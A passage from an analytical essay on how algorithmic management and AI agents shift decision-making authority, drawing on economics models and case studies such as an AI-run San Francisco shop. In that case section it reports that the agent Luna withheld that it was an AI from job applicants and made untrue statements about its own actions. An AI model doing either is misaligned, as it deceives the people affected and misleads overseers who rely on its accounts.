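*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, describes similar conditions for success. Managers improved forecasts by overriding the software selectively when past data were limited or conditions were very uncertain. They did worse when others pressured them or their incentives conflicted with the company's aims. A company could therefore let managers continue to adjust forecasts for new products, for example, without letting them change every forecast.

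Managers may lose discretion even when they use it well, because software can learn from their decisions. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied store managers who changed an automated system's recommended orders, moving some from busy days to quieter ones. The managers seemed to improve on the system because it ignored the cost of handling goods in the store. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes, and it spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with similar amounts of stock. This resembles how Taylor collected workers' knowledge, except that these managers supplied theirs by correcting the software.

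These studies evaluate discretion by its effect on the employer. A recruiter's decision to give a chance to an applicant rated red may be poor for the firm but very good for the applicant. The same is true of a supervisor's decision to excuse a worker's slow week.

### How managers keep control without using threats

Managers also have to deal with people when something goes wrong, which is quite different from predicting sales. Rahman and Valentine (2021), in *How Managers Maintain Control Through Collaborative Repair*, studied clients who hired software developers through an online platform. These "client managers" had plenty of formal power over contractors, since the platform let them withhold pay, demand refunds, cancel projects and give public ratings.

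The researchers read the messages from 84 projects, 42 completed and 42 abandoned. Both groups had problems. Clients complained about the quality of the work in 64% of the completed projects and 48% of the abandoned ones. Contractors failed to respond on time in 52% of the completed projects and 60% of the abandoned ones.

The difference was in how clients reacted. In about half of the abandoned projects, the client threatened to cancel, and in about a quarter, the client threatened to replace the contractor. One contractor said that four out of five bugs were fixed, but the client demanded that the contractor give up five hours' pay. The client then filed a dispute, and the platform automatically ended the project.

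Clients whose projects were completed tried what Rahman and Valentine call "collaborative repair" more often than clients whose projects were not. In these repairs, the two sides explained how they understood the problem and agreed on what to expect from each other. Clients gave specific feedback on the task, combined criticism with praise or accepted part of the blame.

Threats could backfire because a contractor who expected a bad rating could end the contract before the client gave one. The contractor lost the remaining pay but protected their public record, and the client was left with unfinished software.

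The researchers didn't know how a project had ended when they analysed its messages, so their expectations were less likely to bias the analysis. But clients may have made threats because a project was already failing, so the study can't show how many projects a gentler approach would have saved. Employees also can't leave as easily as these contractors, so a supervisor's threats may work better on them. Still, Rahman and Valentine give a good reason to leave managers some discretion over when to use the software's penalties. The supervisor who had a quiet word with the slow picker took a similarly gentle approach, and a system that sends every warning automatically leaves no time for that.

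### What Indian platforms leave to people

Some Indian platforms have removed many of the staff who used to sort out such problems. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 platform workers in and around Delhi and Bengaluru, and 21 executives, business leaders and worker advocates. Workers could once take problems to local company representatives, who often visited them. After the pandemic, platforms sharply reduced the number of representatives and made chatbots the main channel for complaints.

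Workers found chat support useful for urgent problems such as reaching a customer, but not for disputes over pay or closed accounts. Only some platforms let them phone a person directly, so they usually had to submit a request and wait for a call. One interviewee described a food delivery worker who lost 3,200 rupees after a single customer complaint. Some systems could also trigger a dismissal after a set number of infractions, with no clear way to appeal.

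Another interviewee described a warehouse system that reportedly kept enforcing performance targets during a flood. This is a second-hand account of one incident, but it illustrates a risk of removing local discretion. Any supervisor at the site could have seen the water, but the system would have stopped enforcing the targets only if somebody had planned for a flood or somebody nearby had the power to suspend them.

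People at the centre still made important decisions. When delivery workers in Delhi switched off their accounts in a strike over pay cuts, the company raised their pay. Companies normally use data to decide where to put "dark stores", the small warehouses that supply fast deliveries, but one company reportedly opened some on the outskirts of Delhi to meet its targets. Its executives could overrule a model, while local staff had much less power to help a worker who had been penalised unfairly.

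Kumar and Narayanan asked workers who decided their pay and orders, and the workers named supervisors, store managers and "a team in Bangalore". The researchers contrast this belief with the algorithms that manage the work, but the workers were partly right, because people write the rules that the app applies. The workers had no way to find out who these people were or to speak to them. One of the study's authors used to work for a platform, and with only 16 workers, the study can't show how common these experiences are in India.

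### Who gains the discretion

Executives are in the best position to gain. They decide what the software is for, can compare sites they rarely visit, and can usually make exceptions for themselves. But they need other people to explain the results. At LogisticsCorp this gave the process engineers much influence, because they could decide which of several hundred charts showed a problem.

Vendors have the most power over companies that know little about the software. LogisticsCorp depended on AnalyticsTech at first, but it spent several years training its own engineers and then took over the analysis. A smaller company may never be able to do this. It can cancel the contract, but while it keeps the software, it will probably keep many of the vendor's choices, including some it doesn't know about.

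Some of the discretion that managers lose doesn't pass to anyone else. The people who wrote the warehouse's menu of excuses left out heavy goods because they never thought of them. The supervisor can no longer take heavy goods into account, and nobody at the vendor or head office does so instead. The 85% threshold could survive for years in the same way, if HR assumes that the vendor tested it and the vendor assumes that each client will adjust it. Either could change the number in a few minutes, but only the supervisor sees which pickers get the warnings.

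## When better information centralises decisions

A supervisor who knows that a picker was slow because of two days spent fetching heavy goods has information that head office lacks. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether such information can reach the centre and, if it can, who should make the decisions. These questions matter more now because AI can record and analyse much of what local people know. Economists' models give conflicting answers, mostly because they differ in their assumptions about who learns what.

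### What the person on the spot knows

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could have enough information to do this.

Hayek accepted that a group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, as Taylor's planning office did in metal cutting. But much of the economy depends on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper may know which steamers are about to leave half empty, and a factory hand may know which machine is standing idle. A central authority would have to receive such facts as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. A decision may depend on exactly those details, so Hayek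 concluded that planners must leave it to the "man on the spot".

Local people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that they can learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know why it has become scarce.

Hayek wrote about whole economies, but companies face a similar problem, and they usually coordinate their staff with orders rather than prices. A delivery log that shows an eleven-minute stop but not the slow kitchen leaves out local detail, as Hayek's statistics do. His argument assumes that local people can't hand over most of what they know, and that nobody at the centre could take it all in if they did, but advanced AI could weaken both assumptions.

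### When a better-informed boss gets worse results

Better information at the centre can discourage local people from looking for good ideas, so it doesn't always improve decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this effect by distinguishing formal from real authority.

Suppose a regional director and a store manager have to choose a project for a shop. The possible projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The director has formal authority. There are three possibilities:

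- The director finds out what every project is worth, with probability E, and chooses the best one for the company, which is worth B.
- The director doesn't find out but the manager does, with probability (1 − E) × e, where e is the manager's own chance of finding out. The manager recommends a personal favourite and the director approves it. On average it is worth a × B to the company, where a is a number up to 1 that shows how closely the manager's aims match the director's.
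- Neither finds out, and they do nothing.

The manager has real authority only in the second case, so it can be measured as (1 − E)e. The company's expected payoff, before the cost of informing the director, is:

EB + (1 − E)eaB

The figures below are illustrative, with B = 100 and a = 0.6.

| | Director's chance of knowing (E) | Manager's chance of knowing (e) | Manager's real authority | Expected payoff |
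|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the director gets better data | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 53.6 |
| Much better data, and the manager tries as hard as before | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 88.4 |
| Better data, but the manager almost stops trying | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 53.0 |

In the second row, the manager loses three quarters of their real authority and the company gains a lot. In the third row, the director knows far more than before, yet the company is slightly worse off.

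The manager stops trying because the effort is rewarded only when the director doesn't know enough to overrule them. In the model, the manager's reward for becoming informed is proportional to 1 − E, which falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in the third row. That drop wouldn't normally reduce e as far as 0.1. If the cost of effort rises with its square, e falls in the same proportion as the reward, to about 0.44, and the payoff is 63.1. Centralising then still helps, unless the director's new data cost more than 9.5.

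Centralising backfires more easily when the manager's aims are close to the director's. With a = 0.9, the payoff starts at 70.4 and falls to 69.7 after the same moderate drop in effort, even if the data are free. The director gains little by overruling a manager who would usually have chosen well, but still discourages them.

All this assumes that the work requires initiative. Aghion and Tirole contrast such work with jobs where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement. In those jobs, closer monitoring makes people behave better. A company can therefore track how its warehouse workers scan items without losing many ideas, but it can lose many by monitoring its store managers just as closely.

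Subordinates can also keep information from their boss. In the model, they do so when their aims differ enough from the boss's that they expect to lose by being overruled. The Midvale machinists similarly hid how fast they could work. Withholding information is less effective when a phone or sensor records it automatically.

A busy boss can be an advantage for the same reason. A director with forty stores plainly has no time to check each decision, so store managers know their own research will count. A promise not to interfere would be harder to believe. Aghion and Tirole find that the best arrangement always leaves the boss somewhat overloaded. An AI system that summarised every store each morning would remove this protection. The director would then have to give store managers a formal right to decide, or build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters.

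Better data can give subordinates more authority if the data measure results. A company that can pay managers for good results has less reason to check how the managers achieve them. In the 1980s, General Electric's head office largely let its long-established businesses run themselves under strict budgets and bonuses. It was much more involved in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where good results were harder to define in advance.

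### Looking it up or asking the boss

People may also ask a boss for help because they don't know the answer. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains hierarchies as a way to divide up knowledge when it is hard to find the right expert for each problem. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to specialists. This resembles Taylor's exception principle, but here the reason is that training everybody to handle rare problems would waste time.

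A worker should make a decision when learning the answer takes less time than asking a manager; otherwise, the manager should make it. Suppose a problem comes up 20 times a year. A worker would need 300 minutes of training a year to handle it, while each question takes 10 minutes of a manager's time, or 200 minutes a year. Asking takes less time, so the manager decides. If a searchable database then cuts the training to 100 minutes, the worker should decide. If a messaging system later cuts each question to 4 minutes, or 80 minutes a year, the decision goes back to the manager.

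*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea on American and European manufacturers. An earlier version (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, ambassadors sometimes had to decide matters of war and peace because they couldn't easily consult their governments. Now that they can, they make few major decisions. Nurses, however, can use technology to diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor.

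The researchers combined data on each factory's software with a survey of who made which decisions. They looked at three technologies:

| Technology | What it makes cheaper | Who had more or less autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning, which combines a company's data on orders, stock, staff and finance | Finding information | Plant managers had more |
| Computer-assisted design and manufacturing | Solving production problems | Production workers had more |
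| Intranets, or internal company networks | Communicating | Workers and plant managers had less |

For plant managers, autonomy meant control over investment, hiring, new products and sales. For production workers, it meant deciding which tasks to do and how fast to work.

Companies that already trusted their plant managers might have been more likely to buy planning software, so Bloom and colleagues also used differences in adoption that had less to do with trust. For planning software, they used a factory's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading vendor started, because nearer factories were more likely to have the software. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the cost of telecommunications, which affected some industries more than others. Both methods strengthened the results. They are valid only if distance and telecommunications costs affected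 autonomy through the technology alone, which is plausible but hard to prove, especially for distance.

The result for planning software depends on plant managers being able to use the software. The sensors at LogisticsCorp also made information easier to get, but central engineers studied the charts, so knowledge moved to head office. AI could decentralise decisions by telling technicians how to fix a machine, so that they don't need to ask a manager. It could also centralise them by summarising forty sites for a manager who would otherwise rely on forty local managers.

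### When headquarters can own local knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI able to do all the cognitive work humans can would mostly favour centralised decision-making. Their model extends a theory of property rights in which contracts can't cover every situation, so the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. Ownership also affects how hard people try. A café manager who owns the premises can carry on alone if talks with the franchise company break down, so they have a reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

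The model has a headquarters and two café managers, who divide the gains according to what each contributes. Their shares can be worked out as if the three joined the business one at a time, in a random order, and each received whatever their arrival added. Of the six possible orders, a given manager arrives before headquarters in three, after headquarters but before the other manager in one, and last in two.

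If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager who arrives before it can produce nothing. But when they arrive just after it, their effort is worth more because headquarters can coordinate the two cafés, for example by ordering ingredients together. Let λ (lambda) be how many times more it is worth, and let s be the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager who owned a café could produce without headquarters. Arriving last brings the same reward whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. A manager therefore has more reason to make an effort under central ownership if:

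λ/6 > 1/6 + s/2, which is the same as λ > 1 + 3s

Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If coordination makes effort worth 50% more (λ = 1.5), the condition holds as long as a manager working alone would produce less than a sixth of the value. Central ownership may also be better in some cases where the condition fails.

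Next, suppose that each café is useless without local knowledge that only its manager can hold. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a café whose manager hasn't joined, so it can't provide the benefits of coordination to the other café. Central ownership weakens the managers' incentives and does nothing for headquarters, so local ownership is better. This is Hayek's conclusion, and it holds however large the gains from coordination would otherwise be.

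AI can change the result in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into something that headquarters can copy and own, for instance by learning from sales records or from transcripts of skilled people at work. The earlier condition, λ > 1 + 3s, then applies again. AI can also let headquarters handle more information. If it can coordinate only K of N cafés, central ownership is better when:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + s(N + 1)/(N − 1))

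Suppose a chain has ten cafés, λ is 1.5 and s is 0.2. If headquarters can coordinate only five of them, the right-hand side is about 2.5 and the condition fails. If AI raises the number to nine, the right-hand side falls to about 1.4 and the condition holds.

The case for centralising therefore depends on knowledge being transferable and on coordination being worth more than local independence. The model also assumes that people choose the form of ownership with the highest total output and that managers don't hide what they know. It identifies only the most efficient arrangement, so a headquarters that wanted more power could still centralise when doing so is inefficient.

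### Who gets the gains

A more efficient arrangement can still leave the local person worse off. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives a simple example with a wholesaler and a retailer. Their revenue is the square root of W × R, where W is the wholesaler's effort and R is the retailer's, and each party's cost is half the square of its effort. At first, only the retailer understands local customers, so the two bargain and split the revenue equally. Then the wholesaler acquires data and AI that can predict local demand as well as the retailer can.

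The results look like this when scaled up to round numbers of pounds.

| | Only the retailer knows the customers | The wholesaler knows them too |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | £800 | £1,600 |
| Retailer's pay | £400 | £400 |
| Cost of the retailer's effort | £100 | £400 |
| Retailer's net gain | £300 | £0 |
| Wholesaler's net gain | £300 | £800 |

When the wholesaler and retailer split the revenue, neither made enough effort because each received only half of the revenue it added. The wholesaler can now ask for the most productive amount of effort and pay the retailer just enough to accept. The retailer works twice as hard for the same pay. The total net gain rises by a third, from £600 to £800, and the wholesaler receives the full £800.

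This outcome depends on the retailer having nothing else to bargain with. If other wholesalers wanted the same retailer, or if customers came for the retailer's advice, the retailer could probably keep part of the gain. The retailer in this example also has no union to bargain for it, as UPS drivers did.

### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Their clearest evidence on autonomy is Mrs. Fields Cookies, a chain of biscuit shops. In the 1980s, its computer system told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to give out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said that the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

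Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Central managers could see each product's sales almost at once, and they decided which items each shop would stock and how many. But Aghion and Tirole cite a 1993 discussion of Walmart as an example of how the need to respond quickly to customers can push decisions down to local staff. Both descriptions may be right if headquarters chose the stock and shops made other decisions.

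Decisions can also move to the centre without any company reorganising itself, when a chain takes sales from independent shops. Walmart had sales of $10 million in its first full year in Independence, Iowa, but Brynjolfsson and Benzell report that the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. Other shops must have lost nearly $8 million in sales. Over the next four years, about a dozen local businesses closed, and their owners no longer chose what to stock or what to charge.

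The national figures fit this pattern. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown, mainly in sales rather than staff.

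This is good evidence that some industries have become more concentrated, but much weaker evidence about who makes decisions inside companies, since a large chain can leave many choices to its shops. Bloom and colleagues measured autonomy directly and found that technology sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. All of this evidence also comes from firms using much less capable software than the AI in the model. A better test would follow firms before and after they adopt AI and record any change in who decides on stock, hiring and prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves suggest studying whether adoption predicts such changes.

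Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that some decisions will stay local. A system can't use facts that nobody has recorded, a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and people may insist on a human judge even if software could do the job. Local decisions may also be better in turbulent periods, when fast reactions matter most. The merchants who improved on software for growing products had this kind of advantage. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up less of the economy as AI and communications improve, but they don't estimate how quickly.

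### When local people get the AI

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Goldfarb replies that valuable knowledge is often held at headquarters. A franchise company understands marketing and supply chains, while much of the local manager's job is already written in a manual. If AI can copy hard-to-explain knowledge, a café owner could use it to forecast demand and manage stock without a franchise company's help. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at developing new ideas as teams without it.

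The reply fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's condition, λ > 1 + 3s. AI that helps a café owner work alone increases s. If s rises from 0.1 to 0.3, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 90%, instead of more than 30%, for the condition to hold. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will help coordination or independence more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can also move outwards from headquarters, but they expect coordination to matter more where local decisions strongly affect one another.

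Goldfarb also assumes that capable AI will be widely available. The internet and mobile phones spread quickly, and by late 2024 about 40% of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI. But access could be limited if a few developers faced little competition, so Goldfarb emphasises competing models and rules that allow open models. Wide access could also help people carry out cyberattacks or spread misinformation.

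The weakest part of the reply is its example of online platforms. Goldfarb points out that Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, give millions of small sellers tools for payments, logistics and analysis while leaving business decisions to them. But a seller can own a business and still have little real authority over it. Uber drivers own their cars and choose their hours, but Uber sets the fares and knows what each passenger paid. A seller's authority similarly depends on whether the platform shares its data and whether the seller could take their customers elsewhere.

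Both papers discuss the idea, popularised by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that one person with AI could build a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention it as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb suggests that it could equally be radical decentralisation. It would be decentralisation if many people could found such companies and compete with large ones. Power would be concentrated if only a few succeeded, because each founder would control work that once involved the judgement of thousands of people.

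### AI that works and AI that only advises

The effects also depend on what AI can do without a human. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to Garicano's model of workers who pass difficult problems to specialists, whom they call solvers. Each person can solve a certain share of problems, z, and each request for help takes up a fraction h of the time a solver has. One solver can therefore support this many workers:

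n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

If h is 0.5, a solver can support five workers who each solve 60% of their problems alone, or ten who each solve 80%.

Autonomous AI can do the work itself or help others with it, whereas non-autonomous AI can only help. If autonomous AI is about as capable as an ordinary worker, it takes over routine work and some workers become solvers, who answer other workers' questions. But the best solvers switch to supervising AI, so the remaining workers get help from less knowledgeable people and become less productive. If autonomous AI is as capable as a solver, it answers workers' questions, and some solvers have to go back to routine work.

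The table shows the pay that the model's equations imply for people at the two extremes. It uses one of the paper's settings, in which people's knowledge is evenly spread between 0 and 1, h is 0.5 and AI can solve 85% of problems. A completed task is worth 1.

| | Before AI | Autonomous AI | Non-autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who can solve no problems alone | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Person who can solve every problem | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

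The least knowledgeable person gains most from non-autonomous AI, which can only give advice, because that advice is nearly free. The model assumes there are more than enough computers, and those running non-autonomous AI have no other use. Autonomous AI could be used to do the work itself, so a company has to pay for its time. Experts prefer autonomous AI because they can give it routine tasks, while AI that only gives advice competes with them.

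Total output is higher with autonomous AI, but part of it goes to the owners of the computers, who earn nothing from non-autonomous AI in this model. A rule that AI may only advise would therefore reduce inequality among workers but also lower total output.

These results hold only if there is enough work for everyone and some people know more than AI. In an extension where computers outnumber the available tasks, everybody who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. If AI can solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people lose as well.

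Ide and Talamàs study pay and occupations rather than authority, but in their model whoever solves the difficult problems has much of the real authority. With advanced autonomous AI, the least knowledgeable workers turn to AI instead of human experts. Every firm in the model rents the same AI, since none would pay as much for a less capable one. Each firm could then make its own decisions and still get the same answers to difficult questions as its competitors.

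## What AI agents change in management

Economic models usually treat AI as a way to store knowledge or solve problems, but managers also notice what is going on around them, judge work that nobody measures, explain their decisions and cope with surprises. Older software did most of these things badly, so workers and supervisors kept some discretion even when their employer wanted to centralise it.

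They owed this to four limits. Software couldn't use tacit knowledge, such as a machinist's ear for a bad cut. It couldn't judge work that produced nothing it could count. Supervising complicated work closely took too much of a person's time. And a person still had to explain decisions, negotiate and make exceptions. AI agents pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and communicating with people or other systems. They weaken all four limits, but some much more than others.

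### A shop with an AI manager

The best-documented AI manager, an agent named Luna, runs Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and prints. Andon Labs, a startup that looks for ways AI agents fail, opened the shop in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), the startup signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit.

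| | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Running the shop | Chose the stock, prices and opening hours | Signed the lease and set the goal |
| Hiring | Advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers | Employed the staff legally, on guaranteed pay |
| Discipline | Wrote an attendance policy, gave warnings and arranged training | Stepped in when the lateness continued |
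| Dismissal | Recommended it | Asked for the assessment, reviewed it and carried it out |

In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs told the agent to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna had written the attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it.

Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, calls the case an early glimpse of what an AI boss could look like. The case is weak evidence that humans have lost control of dismissals. Andon Labs kept formal authority over the decision. It also kept much of the real authority, because it raised the problem and asked a leading question.

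Luna had more independence in everyday matters. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice on the shop's website, lists orders for greeting cards, deals with artists and changes to employees' schedules among the decisions that no human approved first. An agent's description of its own independence isn't strong evidence, but if it is accurate, the schedule changes probably affected the staff more than the power to recommend dismissal did, since schedules shape every working week.

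Luna also had information power over applicants, because it didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that telling them would confuse candidates and put good ones off. It offered some applicants a job after a single phone call of five to fifteen minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that another agent handled a café's recruitment of a barista from the advertisement to the offer.

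Employees disagreed about working under an AI agent. One told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job they had ever had, while ynet's *לראשונה* (2026), an Israeli news report, describes others who found it sickening. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the late employee much sooner.

The shop is an unusual employer. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except as marketing for Andon Labs. The startup never expected a profit and guaranteed the staff's pay, so it had little reason to push them hard. A retailer with thin margins might give the same agent stricter targets and less supervision.

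The technology is also changing quickly. Luna ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it recommended the dismissal, but a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December, shows the newer Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen. An earlier experiment by Andon Labs and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggests what an upgrade may fix. They put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The shop lost money at first, but most of the loss-making weeks stopped after they gave the agent a better model and better tools. Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts and impostors.

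### What an AI manager doesn't know

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an agent named Mona as manager. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

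The missing stove is the sort of local fact Hayek had in mind, and somebody could fix the problem by giving the agent a list of equipment. Mona's mistake with the tomatoes was different. A language model has plenty of information about sandwiches, but Mona treated spoilage as a storage problem and overlooked what customers expect to eat. In both cases the baristas, who were not managers, supplied the judgement.

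AI has made much more progress with knowledge that leaves a record than with knowledge that doesn't. Taylor's observers had to turn skilled work into written rules, but a current model can learn from examples of the work. In *Humans in the Loop*, a report by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Armstrong and Shah (2026) found companies using AI to predict what their own experts would say. At MFS, a large investment firm, the people who wrote proposals for new clients used to collect answers from specialists across the business. MFS wanted AI to draft those answers from material the firm had already approved.

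Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this transfer of knowledge. MFS still needed an expert to check the drafts. But a specialist whom colleagues consulted every week may now hear from them only when a draft looks wrong, which would give the specialist less influence over the proposal. Investors are also funding more direct copying of workers. The Next Web reports that Skan AI, a startup that observes how office staff work and builds agents to imitate them, has raised $63 million.

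### When software scores every call

*Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) argues that software has overlooked mentoring, informal leadership and creative work because they are hard to measure. Language models could bring some of this work into evaluations, for example by analysing colleagues' feedback. A worker who spends an hour helping a new colleague might then get credit for it. This would also let employers evaluate conversations that nobody used to monitor.

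Algorithmic management is further along in call centres than in most workplaces. Cracked Labs' *Data at Work* draws on more than two decades of research into how call centres use software to monitor staff and control their work. Older systems could time a call, but a person had to listen to judge what the worker said. Puzzel, which sells the newer software, states in *AI Analytics for Contact Centre Quality in Europe* that most centres review only 1–2% of their calls and messages by hand.

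Of the limits on supervision, AI has weakened cost the most. Suppose a call centre has 100 workers who each take 50 six-minute calls a day. One full-time listener can hear about 75 of those 5,000 calls, or 1.5%. Hearing them all would take about 67 listeners, so nobody listened to every call. AI can process all of them at a small fraction of that expense.

Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in Britain in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight centres. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, they report that 81.3% of workers in telecoms and finance centres face constant voice recording. This typically includes sentiment analysis, in which software estimates the feelings people express. The figure counts workers who are recorded, so the share whom AI scores may be somewhat lower.

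Union representatives said that these scores can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. If that part is normally £300 a month, a bad score could cost the worker £120. Some workers saw their scores drop for no apparent reason after the software arrived. Managers and developers usually said that it analysed only the technical content of calls, but many representatives suspected that it also responded to tone or accent and might disadvantage neurodiverse workers. The representatives couldn't check this because the workers didn't know the criteria.

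Employers argue that scoring every call gives a fairer average, and this is partly right. A worker in the example takes about 1,000 calls a month, and a supervisor might hear 15 of them. If scores for single calls typically vary by 20 points, an average of 15 calls will usually be off by about 5 points by chance, and an average of 1,000 by less than 1 point. But if the software takes 3 points off every call because of the worker's accent, the average of 1,000 calls will still be 3 points too low. A biased supervisor does the same harm, but only to one team.

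Supervisors have also lost some of their ability to explain workers' scores. A supervisor who had listened to a call could explain why it scored badly, but Pannini and Benassi found that many managers barely understood how the software reached its results. Workers in ordinary employment can therefore face a problem similar to the secret ratings that Rahman studied on a freelance platform, because the manager they ask may not know the answer.

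### Explaining decisions and handling exceptions

Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the software in call centres where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Those centres may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain the difference. Still, such a review has a good chance of working because the recordings are kept. A manager who doesn't understand a score can listen to the call and judge it independently, although managers only have time to do this for a few calls.

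In many of the centres, however, managers consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt the software. *When Bots Evaluate Humans* (Jason Thatcher and four co-authors, *MIS Quarterly*, January 2026) studies people who had a say before the decision. It concerns ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia and can overrule the site's volunteer editors. The researchers analysed several weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders while the bot was awaiting approval in 2010, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026).

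At the time, ClueBot caught about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism. Contributors objected to some of its decisions. They couldn't change the program themselves, but they could complain to the committee that decided what bots were allowed to do. The committee went back to the developers, who refined ClueBot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge it. Error rates later fell.

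The developers might have reduced the errors anyway, so this single case can't show how much the objections achieved. The contributors had influence because they argued in public and a committee with power over the bot had to listen. A courier filing an appeals form has neither advantage. ClueBot was also much simpler than a current AI agent, and Wikipedia didn't pay its contributors, so a wrong decision removed an edit and hurt some pride but didn't affect their income.

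Luna could handle more of a manager's conversations than ClueBot could. It gave an employee who was late increasingly serious warnings and arranged additional training. Agents can also bargain, but sometimes badly. Anthropic's staff persuaded the agent in their lunchroom to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss. Workers might get generous terms from such a manager until the company limited what the agent could concede.

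AI agents can explain decisions to workers, but the explanations can be false. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists untrue statements by Luna about its own actions. Older programs sent workers standard replies with no useful information. An agent can write a fluent and sympathetic explanation for a low score, and the worker may accept it even if it describes something that had no effect on the score.

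Exceptions are still the hardest part of management for AI agents. Two doctors visited Andon Market in June and tried to buy two mugs. Customers there order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't accept payment because nobody had given them permission. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

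Better AI might have stayed online, but the shop could also have sold the mug by letting the employee take cash. As in the Indian warehouse that kept enforcing its targets during a flood, the person who could see the problem lacked the authority to solve it. More reliable agents could make such failures rarer, but they could also give companies even less reason to leave authority with staff.

### From doing the work to checking it

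Most companies use AI in less dramatic ways than Andon Labs. The MIT working group studied more than 20 of them, mainly large employers in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. The group interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school.

Armstrong and Shah's main finding was that people moved from carrying out a task to supervising it. Lawyers reviewed documents that AI had already searched, and some customer service staff began to oversee customers' conversations with a chatbot. Armstrong and Shah compare this with machinists who went from operating a mill by hand to watching a computer-controlled one, an example Braverman also used to show how workers lose their skill.

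Armstrong and Shah don't share Braverman's conclusion and argue that employers have a great deal of choice. Operators in nuclear power plants supervise automated systems and generally have interesting, well-paid jobs, while people who watch factory machines often earn less. The working group found no consistent effect of AI on the skills that companies needed. Some tools let a novice do what had taken years to learn, while others required at least as much expertise as before because somebody had to spot the errors.

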